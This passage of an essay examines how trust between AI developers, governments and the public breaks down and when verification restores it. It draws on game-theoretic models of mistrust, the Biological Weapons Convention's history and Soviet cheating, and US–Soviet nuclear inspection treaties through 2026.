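# How trust between AI developers, governments and the public breaks down, and when verification restores it

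## What trust means here, and how it is lost

Cooperation on AI safety means that companies and governments accept limits on how they build and use AI. A company might promise not to sell a model until it passes certain tests, or a state might cap the computing power used to train a model. But a company that waits may lose customers to one that does not, and a state that respects a cap may fall behind one that secretly breaks it. Whether anyone accepts a limit therefore depends heavily on what they believe about everyone else. When the parties distrust each other, agreements that would have benefited all of them can fail. The usual remedy, which sometimes works, is verification, meaning procedures by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

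Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose models. Before one of them slows down, it must believe that its rivals will not use the delay to overtake it, and that a government with access to its models and records will neither leak them nor use them against it for an unrelated purpose. A state must believe that a rival state is not secretly training models it promised not to train. It also depends on domestic companies to report truthfully what their models can do, because they usually know more than its officials. Nobody signs agreements on the public's behalf, but people accept limits too. Users put up with identity checks or delays to useful models, and voters who would prefer a ban settle for rules. They are more likely to do so if they think that companies and officials describe the risks honestly and that the rules also bind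 the powerful.

Political scientists who model conflict define trust more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as one party's estimate of the probability that another prefers to cooperate as long as nobody exploits it. Trust in this sense comes in degrees and concerns what the other party wants. People don't need to trust a company that obeys a rule only because it fears the fine, even if it behaves very well, but they do need to trust the inspector.

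Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, distinguish three ways poor information leads to conflict. Mistrust is uncertainty about what the other party wants or can do. Misperception is mistaking a cooperative act for a hostile one because one observes actions imperfectly. Misunderstanding is not knowing how the other party perceived one's past actions.

Suppose a country builds a large data centre for its hospitals and weather service. AI chips are a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses, so a rival may mistake the building for a military project. Acting on this misperception, the rival starts a military project of its own. The first country doesn't know that its data centre frightened anyone, so it sees unprovoked aggression. This misunderstanding leaves both sides more mistrustful than before. The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky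 find the same pattern in the dispute over Taiwan. Most Americans thought a visit there by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, fitted the existing arrangement, while China saw it as a significant escalation.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, two parties that would both prefer restraint compete because each fears the other will not restrain itself. Jean-Jacques Rousseau described something close to it in 1755. Two hunters can bring down a stag if both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone, and a hunter who doubts his companion will settle for the hare.

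In the version that Acemoglu and Wolitzky use, two parties choose at the same moment whether to restrain themselves or compete. A well-meaning party gets these payoffs:

| | The other restrains itself | The other competes |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain oneself** | 1 | −l |
| **Compete** | g | 0 |

A party that holds back while the other competes loses l, which is greater than zero. A party that competes while the other holds back gains g, which is less than 1, so a well-meaning party does not want to exploit the other and would hold back if it were sure the other would too. A hostile party always competes. Neither party knows which type it faces. Each assigns probability m to the other being hostile. This probability is the measure of mistrust, and trust is 1 − m.

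Take a well-meaning party that expects any well-meaning counterpart to hold back. Restraint brings it 1 with probability 1 − m and −l with probability m. Competing brings it g with probability 1 − m and otherwise nothing. Restraint is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

(1 − m) − ml ≥ (1 − m)g,

which rearranges to

m ≤ 1/(1 + l/(1 − g)).

With g = 0.5 and l = 1, the cutoff is one third. Two parties with good intentions will compete if either thinks the chance that the other is hostile exceeds one in three. Peace therefore requires trust on both sides. A party that everyone knows to be harmless will still compete if it mistrusts its counterpart, and the counterpart, foreseeing this, will compete too. Even when m is below the cutoff, peace is possible but not certain, because if each party expects the other to compete, competing is the best reply at any level of mistrust.

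The cutoff falls as the stakes rise. In a race where a lead of a few months decides a great deal, g might be 0.9, and then peace requires m to be no higher than one in eleven. A larger l also lowers the cutoff, as when a party that falls behind cannot catch up. This is one reason to expect trouble over AI even between parties that think fairly well of each other, though nobody has measured g or l for any real AI race.

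Misperception enters once one party moves first and the other watches before replying. Let p be the probability that the watcher mistakes restraint for competition. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that the opposite mistake never happens: a hostile act always looks hostile. The watcher who sees a hostile-looking act then has two explanations. A hostile party would certainly have produced it, and a well-meaning one would have produced it with probability p. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, mistrust rises from m to

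1/(1 + p(1 − m)/m).

If mistrust starts at 10% and p is 0.1, a single hostile-looking signal raises mistrust to about 53%. That is well above the cutoff of one third, so cooperation stops. If p is 0.01, a well-meaning party sends such signals a tenth as often, but each one raises mistrust to about 92%, because the observer knows that mistakes are rare and concludes that this is probably not one. Better monitoring may therefore not produce trust by itself, because an observer with excellent instruments is right more often but is much harder to persuade on the rare occasions when the instruments are wrong.

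### Whether both sides can see the mistake

What happens next depends on who knows about the error. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the two parties, A and B, meet repeatedly and take turns moving first. Each cares only about the current round, so neither holds back to earn a reputation.

The calculation is slightly different for the party that moves first. If it opens by competing, a wary counterpart competes too, and the first mover gets 0. If it opens with restraint, the counterpart responds with restraint only if it is well-meaning and reads the move correctly, which has probability (1 − m)(1 − p). Opening with restraint is worthwhile if that probability is at least l/(1 + l), or one half in the example. A party will therefore open with restraint only if its mistrust, m, is at most about 44% when p is 0.1, or about 49% when p is 0.01.

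Suppose A opens with restraint and B misreads it. In the first case, A can see what B saw. B becomes much more mistrustful and starts to compete, but A knows why and has learned nothing bad about B. So A keeps making friendly openings until B reads one correctly. In this model a hostile party never restrains itself, so one friendly act seen clearly proves good intentions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two well-meaning parties in this position end up cooperating, however unlucky they were at the start. This is a good argument for confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice, that reduce uncertainty without limiting what anyone may build. A hotline does little to prevent mistakes, but it lets one side find out that the other is alarmed, and by what.

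More often, A doesn't know what B saw. B misreads A's opening and competes when its own turn to open comes. A now sees what looks like unprovoked hostility. B may be hostile, B may have misread A in the first round, or A may be misreading B now. Because either of two accidents could explain what A sees, A has weaker evidence against B than B had against A. A's mistrust rises to about 37% if p is 0.1, and to about 85% if p is 0.01.

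The first figure is under the limit of 44%, so A is willing to make another friendly opening. The second is far over its limit of 49%. A competes in the third round, as B expected, and B learns nothing from it, because by then A would compete whether it was hostile or not. Neither will ever again produce evidence that could change the other's mind. One mistake in the first exchange has trapped them permanently, though both would have preferred peace throughout. With p at 0.01, that mistake will happen to one well-meaning pair in a hundred.

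Real quarrels also have two incompatible starting points. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote Richard English, a historian of the Irish Republican Army, on Northern Ireland: "We all have different starting points for evil." But most long conflicts also end, which a theory of permanent traps cannot explain. An earlier paper, *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014), presents a model in which they end because memory is short. Officials retire, and their successors know how the other side behaved most recently but not how the quarrel began. The successors can still reason that the longer two groups have dealt with each other, the more chances there have been for an accident, and the less their present hostility reveals about what either of them wants. Eventually the party whose turn it is to move first decides that the quarrel could easily have started by mistake, and tries restraint. Peace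 returns if the other side is well-meaning and reads the gesture correctly, and it lasts until the next misreading.

Their main example is Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought civil wars in 1851, 1854, 1859–63, 1876, 1884–85, 1895 and 1899–1902. The two parties then lived in relative peace for four decades, until the murder of a Liberal leader in 1948 set off the worst war of all. Hard-liners such as the Conservative Laureano Gómez brokered the power-sharing agreement that ended it in 1957. This history fits the model, but it would also fit many others.

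In the running example, the parties make a fresh start every second round if p is 0.1, but only every twelfth round if p is 0.01. Rarer mistakes therefore start fewer conflicts, but each conflict lasts longer. Two well-meaning parties spend about 14.5% of rounds in conflict at the higher error rate and about 6.3% at the lower one, so a tenfold improvement in accuracy reduces conflict by only a little more than half. Pushing p towards zero never brings the figure below about 5.7%. Conflict disappears in the model when m and p fall together. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that mediators and international bodies will achieve little by providing clearer information unless initial suspicion is also lower or each side has some way to learn what the other has misread.

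Agreements also have to hold against parties that, unlike those discussed so far, would rather cheat than cooperate. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model this case as an inspection game, a kind of model that military planners and arms control specialists began to use in the 1960s. An inspector wants to punish violators and leave honest parties alone, but must rely on an imperfect alarm. If the other party never cheated, every alarm would be a false alarm, so the inspector would stop responding and cheating would become worthwhile. If the other party always cheated, the inspector would respond every time, and cheating would not be worthwhile. The two settle somewhere in between, where the other party cheats just often enough to make alarms worth acting on.

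With the same g and l as before, an inspector acts only if an alarm is at least one-third likely to be genuine. The tempted party then commits a violation about 4.8% of the time if honest behaviour sets off the alarm in one case out of ten, and about 0.5% of the time if it does so in one case out of a hundred. Cutting false alarms tenfold therefore cuts violations almost tenfold, so accurate checks help more against a tempted party than between two frightened ones. But the tempted party may refuse to admit a more accurate inspector, because information that proves compliance can also expose secrets an opponent could exploit. This is the transparency-security trade-off.

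### How a first step can rebuild trust

The parties in these models are too short-sighted to invest in trust. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that a leader who looks further ahead might escape a trap with a gesture that is hard to misread, as Nelson Mandela did at the 1995 Rugby World Cup by wearing the jersey of a South African team that people associated with apartheid. But a hostile leader who looks ahead can also make conciliatory gestures to lull the other side, so not every such gesture deserves belief.

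Most later work on reassurance builds on *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000). The paper argues that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Their first step can then be a costly signal, an act that shows good intentions because a party with bad intentions would find it too risky. Kydd's model has two rounds, and the second has higher stakes. The step taken in the first round has to be risky enough to be informative but safe enough for a nervous party to take. Kydd had in mind the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev set out to reassure the West.

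The payoffs from a laboratory test in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) make the gap between the two requirements easy to see. In units of 33 cents, a well-meaning player in the second round earned 3 if both players cooperated, 2 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 if both defected and 0 for cooperating with a defector. A hostile player earned 2 if both cooperated and 3 for defecting on a cooperator, with the other payoffs unchanged. Let t be trust, and let a be the first round's stakes as a multiple of the second's.

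A hostile player who fakes goodwill in the first round gives up a units, whatever the partner does. The payoff for this comes in the second round, when a duped partner cooperates and the faker earns 3 where it would otherwise have earned 1. A partner who is there to dupe turns up with probability t, so the trick is worth 2t on average, and it does not pay if

a > 2t.

A well-meaning player who cooperates in the first round gains a units if the partner is well-meaning too and loses a units if the partner is hostile. Cooperating also opens the way to a second round worth an extra 2t on average. The risk is worth taking as long as

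a(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t.

If trust is one third, hostile players will refuse any first step worth between two thirds of the main stakes and twice the main stakes, while well-meaning players will accept it. If trust is only 10%, the step must be worth between 20% and 25% of the main stakes to have this effect. The range narrows as trust falls but never disappears, so Kydd concluded that well-meaning states can always find a way to reassure each other, however little they trust each other at first.

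That conclusion is meant to rebut offensive realism, the view that states can never be confident of one another's intentions and must prepare for the worst. According to Yoder and Haynes, offensive realists object that a frightened state will find any meaningful concession too dangerous to make, while a hostile state would also happily make any concession that feels safe. Believable signals of goodwill would then hardly ever occur. Kydd replies that being exploited hurts hostile and well-meaning states equally, but only a hostile state gives up the chance to exploit others when it cooperates. It will therefore always balk at some step that a well-meaning state would accept.

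The reply is logically valid but hard for the people involved to carry out. With trust at 10%, they have to hit a target between 20% and 25% of the main stakes without being able to look up either t or the other side's payoffs.

Yoder and Haynes ran sessions at Purdue University with 321 subjects, nearly all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. A computer paired the players at random and told each player their own type and the chance (one third, one half or two thirds) that their partner was well-meaning. First-round stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2 times the second-round stakes. Between the two rounds, players guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and stated how sure they were.

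The mechanism worked as Kydd described. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of cooperative first moves came from well-meaning players, so such a move gave the partner little evidence of good intentions. At the highest stakes, nearly 85% did, but few players risked one. Pairs of well-meaning players did best at intermediate stakes.

However, when prior trust was low, well-meaning pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time even at intermediate stakes, including stakes at which the theory predicts that they will always cooperate. The highest cooperation rate in any condition was 54%, at high prior trust, where players should have been willing to cooperate without a signal. Yoder and Haynes had designed the experiment to favour the theory, which predicts that every well-meaning pair will cooperate in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes.

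Much of the shortfall came from needless pessimism. Yoder and Haynes identified the situations in which a well-meaning player would have gained on average by cooperating in the first round, given how the other subjects actually behaved. Players defected in 43.4% of these situations. In one of them, with high trust and a first round worth 0.6 times as much as the second, the expected payoff was 91 cents for cooperating and 65 cents for defecting. The players who defected also judged their partners less accurately. After seeing a partner cooperate, they raised their trust by an average of 0.19, compared with 0.25 among those who had cooperated themselves, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79%.

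Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as an account of what rational states must do but may still describe how some people behave. That seems right, though their subjects were students playing strangers for a dollar. Unlike them, negotiators can talk to each other and have analysts and time. Negotiators also have far more to lose, and superiors who will not forgive them for trusting the wrong party.

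Psychology offers a reason for the pessimism. In *Bad World*, Johnson and Tierney (2019) gather evidence for a negativity bias, a tendency to give bad news more weight than equally strong good news. People find one angry face in a crowd of happy ones faster than one happy face among angry ones. The median subject said a murderer would have to save 25 lives, risking his own each time, before they would forgive him. Johnson and Tierney see the same bias between states. When the Soviet Union cut its conventional forces in the 1950s and 1960s, the US government did not think better of its motives. The public's trust is also easier to lose than to gain. In a study of the Israeli–Palestinian peace process, media reports that things were getting worse lowered people's expectations, while reports of improvement had no significant effect.

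Overweighting bad news may simply be prudent, just as a smoke detector that sometimes goes off over burnt toast is better than one that misses a fire. Johnson and Tierney doubt this explanation, because the exaggeration is often strong enough to harm the states that engage in it, and because the archives contain little evidence that leaders chose it deliberately. The second reason is weaker, since a cautious official may never write such a rule down. Under either explanation, a hostile-looking act counts for more than a friendly one, so a party will need several friendly acts to recover from a single incident, rather than the one that would be enough in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model.

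Friendly acts also do less to reassure the people who most need reassurance. In *Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun ran two survey experiments on Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. They tested whether people interpret a costly signal the same way whatever they already believe, as Kydd's theory assumes, or whether their beliefs affect how they interpret it. The signals mostly persuaded the respondents who had needed reassurance least.

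## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspections

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its stocks while American and foreign journalists watched. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to build a new biological weapons programme, far more ambitious than its existing one, even though the American gesture seemed well suited to reassuring a suspicious rival. In April 1972 the Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such programmes.

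The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. It came into force on 26 March 1975 and gained its 189th member, Kiribati, in May 2025, according to *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*. Because the treaty does not ban any particular germ, a laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Anyone checking whether a state is complying therefore has to find out what the bacteria are for.

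The convention has no inspectors to check whether states comply. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of why states manage to control some weapons and not others, gives several reasons. The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors on its territory, and the negotiators knew that useful inspections would have to cover laboratories and companies all over the world. American officials also thought they could do without inspections, because they saw little military value in biological weapons and so assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, which Russia inherited.

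### What the Soviet Union built

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, dates the Soviet decision to between 1969 and 1971 and credits it to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, and General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military's biological work. They proposed using genetic engineering, then new, to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural ones.

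Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation set up in 1973. At its height it employed roughly 30,000 people at several dozen institutes and plants, some of which also did real medical work. The military also had its own laboratories. The whole programme was kept more secret than even nuclear weapons, because it was about to become illegal.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and drifted over the districts downwind. At least 66 people died. For more than a decade, Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. People do catch anthrax that way, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Western governments were suspicious, but they had no right to inspect the site and organised no joint response.

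### What Soviet officials believed about the United States

Zilinskas and his colleague Milton Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for more than a decade. All those who had worked in the secret laboratories had attended briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. On this view, Nixon had closed the government laboratories and quietly moved the work to universities and private companies. Some scientists took this for crude propaganda, but military scientists and planners may well have believed it. When the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial.

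Soviet officers also read American journals. In 1970 a US Army staff college magazine ran a lead article on "ethnic weapons", which would harm only populations lacking a natural defence against them. In the Soviet Union, an article like that would almost always have meant the government approved of the idea, and Zilinskas thinks the Soviet military probably read the American one the same way.

In the late 1960s, American intelligence fed the Soviet Union false information implying that the United States had a clandestine biological weapons programme. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who was secretly working for the Americans. Garthoff (2000) describes his part in the deception in *Polyakov's Run*. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons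 Program*). They also think the false belief may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax work (Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). American intelligence created this misperception deliberately, whereas those in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model happen by accident.

It is hard to say how much the belief mattered. The Soviet documents on the decision remain secret, and no participant has described it. Most of the witnesses are Biopreparat scientists, who lacked the clearance to know the reasons for their superiors' decisions. The heads of Soviet intelligence saw the raw reports and, Zilinskas argues, must have known that the American programme had ended.

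The programme's promoters had other motives too. Ovchinnikov wanted money for Soviet biology, which had lost a generation to the state's ban on orthodox genetics. According to former colleagues, he said the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. It seems likely that many of the people who did the work sincerely feared a hidden American programme, and that this fear suited those who wanted the work done. Sceptics on the General Staff would have found it hard to dispute intelligence reports they could not check.

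Kydd's theory of reassurance suggests another reason why Nixon's gesture achieved so little. His administration had concluded that biological weapons were not militarily useful, so it gave up little by renouncing them, and a hostile government might have done the same.

### Why the visits of the 1990s failed

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American and British intelligence had suspected a Soviet programme for years, but Pasechnik's account was detailed enough for President George Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher to confront the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) describes internal papers, published by the National Security Archive in 2010, in which Soviet leaders debated the cover-up as they faced these protests. Gorbachev nevertheless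 invited the two governments to visit Biopreparat.

*The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly 2002), by a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, is the best account of what followed. Negotiations over access gave the Soviet side months to clean up and rehearse its explanations. The visitors went to four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, their hosts used quarantine as a pretext to keep them out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technicians admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the staff said the enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat, took part on the Soviet side. He later also defected, confirmed that the hosts had deceived the visitors, and published a memoir, *Biohazard*, under the name Ken Alibek (Alibek and Handelman 1999).

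In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention and ordered the offensive programme to stop. That September the United States, Britain and Russia agreed that Russia would open any non-military biological site at any time, as long as trade secrets were protected. The process had failed by 1996.

The main problem was that the military laboratories stayed closed to visitors. Kelly argues that Biopreparat was only a peripheral part of the programme, so even perfect access to it would not have settled the central question. Russia also never gave a convincing account of its past work. The Americans and British described their own old programmes in confidence in April 1994, but Russia gave nothing in return until October, and its account fell well short of what they had expected. The rules for visits caused further disputes. Each round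 covered four sites, and Russia counted two adjacent suspicious plants as separate sites, so the visitors could see the second only by giving up a visit elsewhere.

Russia also insisted on return visits, so the Americans and British, who had wanted to investigate Russia, had to answer counter-accusations. Soviet visitors who saw derelict equipment from before 1969 said that the United States had mothballed its weapons capacity. In 1994 Russian teams visited two plants of the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its trade secrets that it let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to have harmed Pfizer's business, but they alarmed the whole American pharmaceutical industry.

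Washington and London also lost interest, because other disputes with Moscow looked easier to settle. The last step was an unanswered letter from the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, to the US secretary of state in April 1996.

The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites he knew. Three of the four plants visited in 1993 and 1994 showed signs of activity that should have ended by 1975, such as large production lines in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons. Some equipment was gone and some plants had changed their use, though perhaps because money was short rather than because of the inspectors. But the visits could not show that Russia had ended its weapons programme. A host who refuses access may be protecting a legitimate secret or an illegal one, and after years of lies the Americans and British usually assumed it was illegal. Under Vladimir Putin,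 Russian officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

### The protocol of 2001

Between 1995 and 2001, the convention's members negotiated a protocol to add the inspections it lacked. States would have to declare relevant facilities and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001. Other governments knew that Washington disliked the draft, but few expected it to reject the negotiations as well (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002, *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*).

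The United States argued that the protocol would expose trade secrets and research on defences against biological attack without catching cheats. The drug industry agreed, and Kelly counts its anger over the Pfizer visits among the causes of the rejection. The United States may also have had a less creditable reason. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed American biodefence research that came close to the limits of the treaty. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) cites diplomats who said the United States had left this work out of its annual declarations to other members. These declarations are a confidence-building measure, and the omission gave other states a reason to doubt American openness.

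That December, less than two hours before a review conference was due to close, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. In exchange, it offered annual meetings without the power to negotiate. The conference adjourned for eleven months, and by September 2002 the United States opposed even the annual meetings.

### Whether anyone can verify biology

Vaynman and Volpe offer a general explanation for failures like this one, based on two variables that describe each technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look closely. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is used everywhere, a close inspection will expose a great deal that has nothing to do with the treaty. The two variables determine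 how severe this transparency-security trade-off is.

| | **Few uses** | **Many uses** |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to a treaty | Warships: secrets at risk, but little need for inspectors |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel: close inspection needed, and tolerable | Biotechnology, cyber weapons, satellites: the "dead zone" |

Biology scores very low on distinguishability. The agents are microscopic, the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory that studies defences against a disease has to handle it. Biology is also highly integrated into the civilian economy. American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982, and by 2000 there were more than 125. So biology falls in the dead zone, where Vaynman and Volpe expect almost no treaties. The convention is the one exception, and they consider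 it flawed because nobody can verify it.

The theory fits 2001 better than 1972. The technique that made genetic engineering commercially important was developed in 1973, a year after the signing, and Soviet secrecy would have been enough to keep inspectors out anyway. Vaynman and Volpe's online appendix raises a harder problem. It scores chemical technology the same as biology, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, little integration into the armed forces and high integration into the economy. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections. The appendix explains that the chemical industry was older, already heavily regulated and had fewer secrets worth stealing. That is plausible, but it means the value of an industry's secrets matters as well as how widely the economy uses the technology.

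Sceptics of verification go further and say that inspectors could learn little even with good access. openDemocracy points out that findings at a biotechnology plant may be inconclusive, since such plants ordinarily use the same equipment and materials that a weapon would require. Secrecy at a military laboratory proves nothing either, because the convention permits defensive research. Kelly, who wanted verification to work, doubted that any procedure yet devised could establish whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good.

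However, the trilateral visits turned up aerosol test chambers and production lines that made no sense for the work their owners described. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays on discouraging states from acquiring these weapons, Paxton argues that ambiguity is greatest at the research stage and shrinks as a state moves towards production and testing. Inspections can also clear the innocent. When Russian visitors suspected Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool, of making anthrax, it gave them access with help from government advisers and showed that it had never done prohibited work. Rissanen adds that without a verification system, states can make accusations freely, with no agreed way to settle them.

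Both sides are partly right, because they set different standards. Inspectors with free access and a defector's information have a fair chance of finding a programme as large as the Soviet one. They will probably miss a small one, and they cannot prove that a large country has no programme at all.

### Whether the cheating discredited later agreements

A discovered violation can lower trust in the state that cheated. It can also lower trust in later agreements of the same kind, whoever signs them, because it shows that such cheating can go unproved for years. Suppose officials think their monitoring is equally likely to be good, with a 90% chance of exposing a large programme within fifteen years, or poor, with a 20% chance. If they then learn that such a programme ran for fifteen years without exposure, the probability that their monitoring is good drops from 50% to about 11%.

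The damage to trust in Russia showed in April 2002, when the US government declined to certify that Russia was complying with the convention. This held up an American programme to reduce the threat from Russia's weapons complex. There is also some evidence of wider damage. Volpe's essay in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* attributes the protocol's failure partly to Russia's intransigence over its alleged violations, along with opposition from countries in the global south.

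But the exposure of Soviet cheating did not stop states from seeking a stronger treaty, since the protocol negotiations began three years after Yeltsin's admission. Britain heard the same defectors and sent people on the same visits, yet it used what it learned to help design the protocol and still supported the negotiations when the United States walked out. In January 1993, four months after the trilateral agreement, the United States and Russia both signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. The administration that rejected the protocol had been in office for only six months and turned against several other international agreements that year.

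A narrower version of the mechanism still holds. Soviet cheating discredited a ban that relied on promises, and most governments responded by asking for inspections. The trilateral process weakened the case for inspections, because experts who knew where to look came home without an answer and American companies decided they never wanted to be inspected again.

### The talks in 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the convention's members set up a working group on how to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a day-by-day account by the observer Richard Guthrie, describes the group's meeting in Geneva in August 2026. By the end, delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5% of the text of their report. None of that text is binding until they adopt the whole report by consensus.

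Even if the delegates succeed, no inspector will visit a laboratory. The draft would create another group to continue discussing verification. Delegates have agreed on most of the topics the group may discuss, but the United States has raised questions about whether any arrangements could be legally binding. Russia and Iran objected to parts of the text in earlier sessions. Russia also wants members to consider its proposal for declarations about military laboratories abroad, and it has made accusations against the United States over such laboratories for years.

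The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference follows in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process could implode if the session fails. Guthrie doubts that many states would then pay for another four years of talks. A few delegates already wonder privately whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession.

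## Nuclear arms treaties from 1987 to 2026

Nuclear missiles are much easier to check than germs. They are large, no country has more than a few thousand of them, and they have no civilian use, so an inspector can count them without learning much about the rest of the economy. For most of the Cold War this made little difference, because the Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors onto its bases until the late 1980s. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has since fallen from about 70,000 to roughly 12,000, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* attributes the decline partly to a series of treaties. The last of them, between the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026.

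### How the Soviet Union came to accept inspectors

In the early 1980s, many American officials assumed, with or without evidence, that the Soviet Union cheated on its treaties. When it seemed to comply, they suspected it was hiding the real violations. Allan Krass, a specialist in verification, pointed out in 1985 that checks could never build trust under these assumptions, because a clean result would only lead to demands for more checks. Soviet negotiators replied that an agreement needs some trust to begin with. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) describes how this deadlock ended.

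Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, thought the superpowers were caught in a security dilemma. He accepted that Soviet forces in Europe, which were organised for attack, had given the West good reason to be afraid. In January 1986 he made his first big gesture, proposing to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. Announcing it required no sacrifice from the Soviet Union, and the United States rejected it.

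A few months later Gorbachev took the harder step of telling Oleg Grinevsky, his negotiator at a Stockholm conference on military activity in Europe, to accept on-site inspections. The General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB objected. At Politburo meetings Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, repeatedly accused Grinevsky of treason.

Gorbachev made three more concessions in 1987. In February he dropped his demand for limits on Reagan's planned missile shield as a condition of a deal on intermediate-range missiles. In June the Soviet Union accepted inspections at missile factories and stores, and in July it offered to give up these missiles in Asia as well as Europe. The Reagan administration offered nothing equivalent, but it didn't take advantage of him either. Abraham Sofaer, then the State Department's legal adviser, later recalled that the administration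 had made it a rule not to challenge the legitimacy of the Soviet system, let other disputes stop the arms talks, or gloat in public when the Soviet side gave way.

### What the INF Treaty required

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By the 1991 deadline, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The gap in warheads was even wider because the main Soviet missile, the SS-20, carried three.

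Inspectors watched the destruction and visited declared bases at short notice. Production was harder to check. A factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two looked much alike from the outside, so satellites could not show whether the factory had stopped making the banned SS-20.

The solution was to station up to 30 American monitors at the factory gate, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could measure and X-ray anything leaving the plant that was big enough to hold an SS-20, and have a few canisters opened each year. But they had no right to walk around inside, so they could check what the factory produced without learning how it was made. Soviet monitors did the same job at a rocket plant in Magna, Utah.

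During the talks, the United States asked for the right to inspect any suspicious site at any time. It dropped the idea once the Soviet side seemed willing to agree, partly because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right in American defence plants.

When Reagan signed the INF Treaty in 1987, he quoted a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". Wheeler and his co-authors think he had the relationship slightly wrong, because accepting verification can itself require trust, although people often describe it as a substitute. A leader who admits foreign inspectors exposes his country to spying and himself to accusations of treason. Gorbachev took that risk, they argue, because he had come to trust Reagan personally.

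The evidence for this is mixed. Several of Gorbachev's aides remembered that he spoke of Reagan differently after the two met at Reykjavik in October 1986. However, he had already accepted inspections at Stockholm, and records from the time show less warmth than the memoirs. In his memoir, Gorbachev called his April 1987 meeting with Secretary of State George Shultz a milestone, but in his report to the Politburo he complained that Shultz had brought nothing new, and at the meeting itself he accused the administration of extortion. Two months later he accepted the factory inspections anyway. He seems to have trusted Reagan not to exploit or humiliate him, and to have expected little more.

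### Whether Gorbachev's concessions were costly signals

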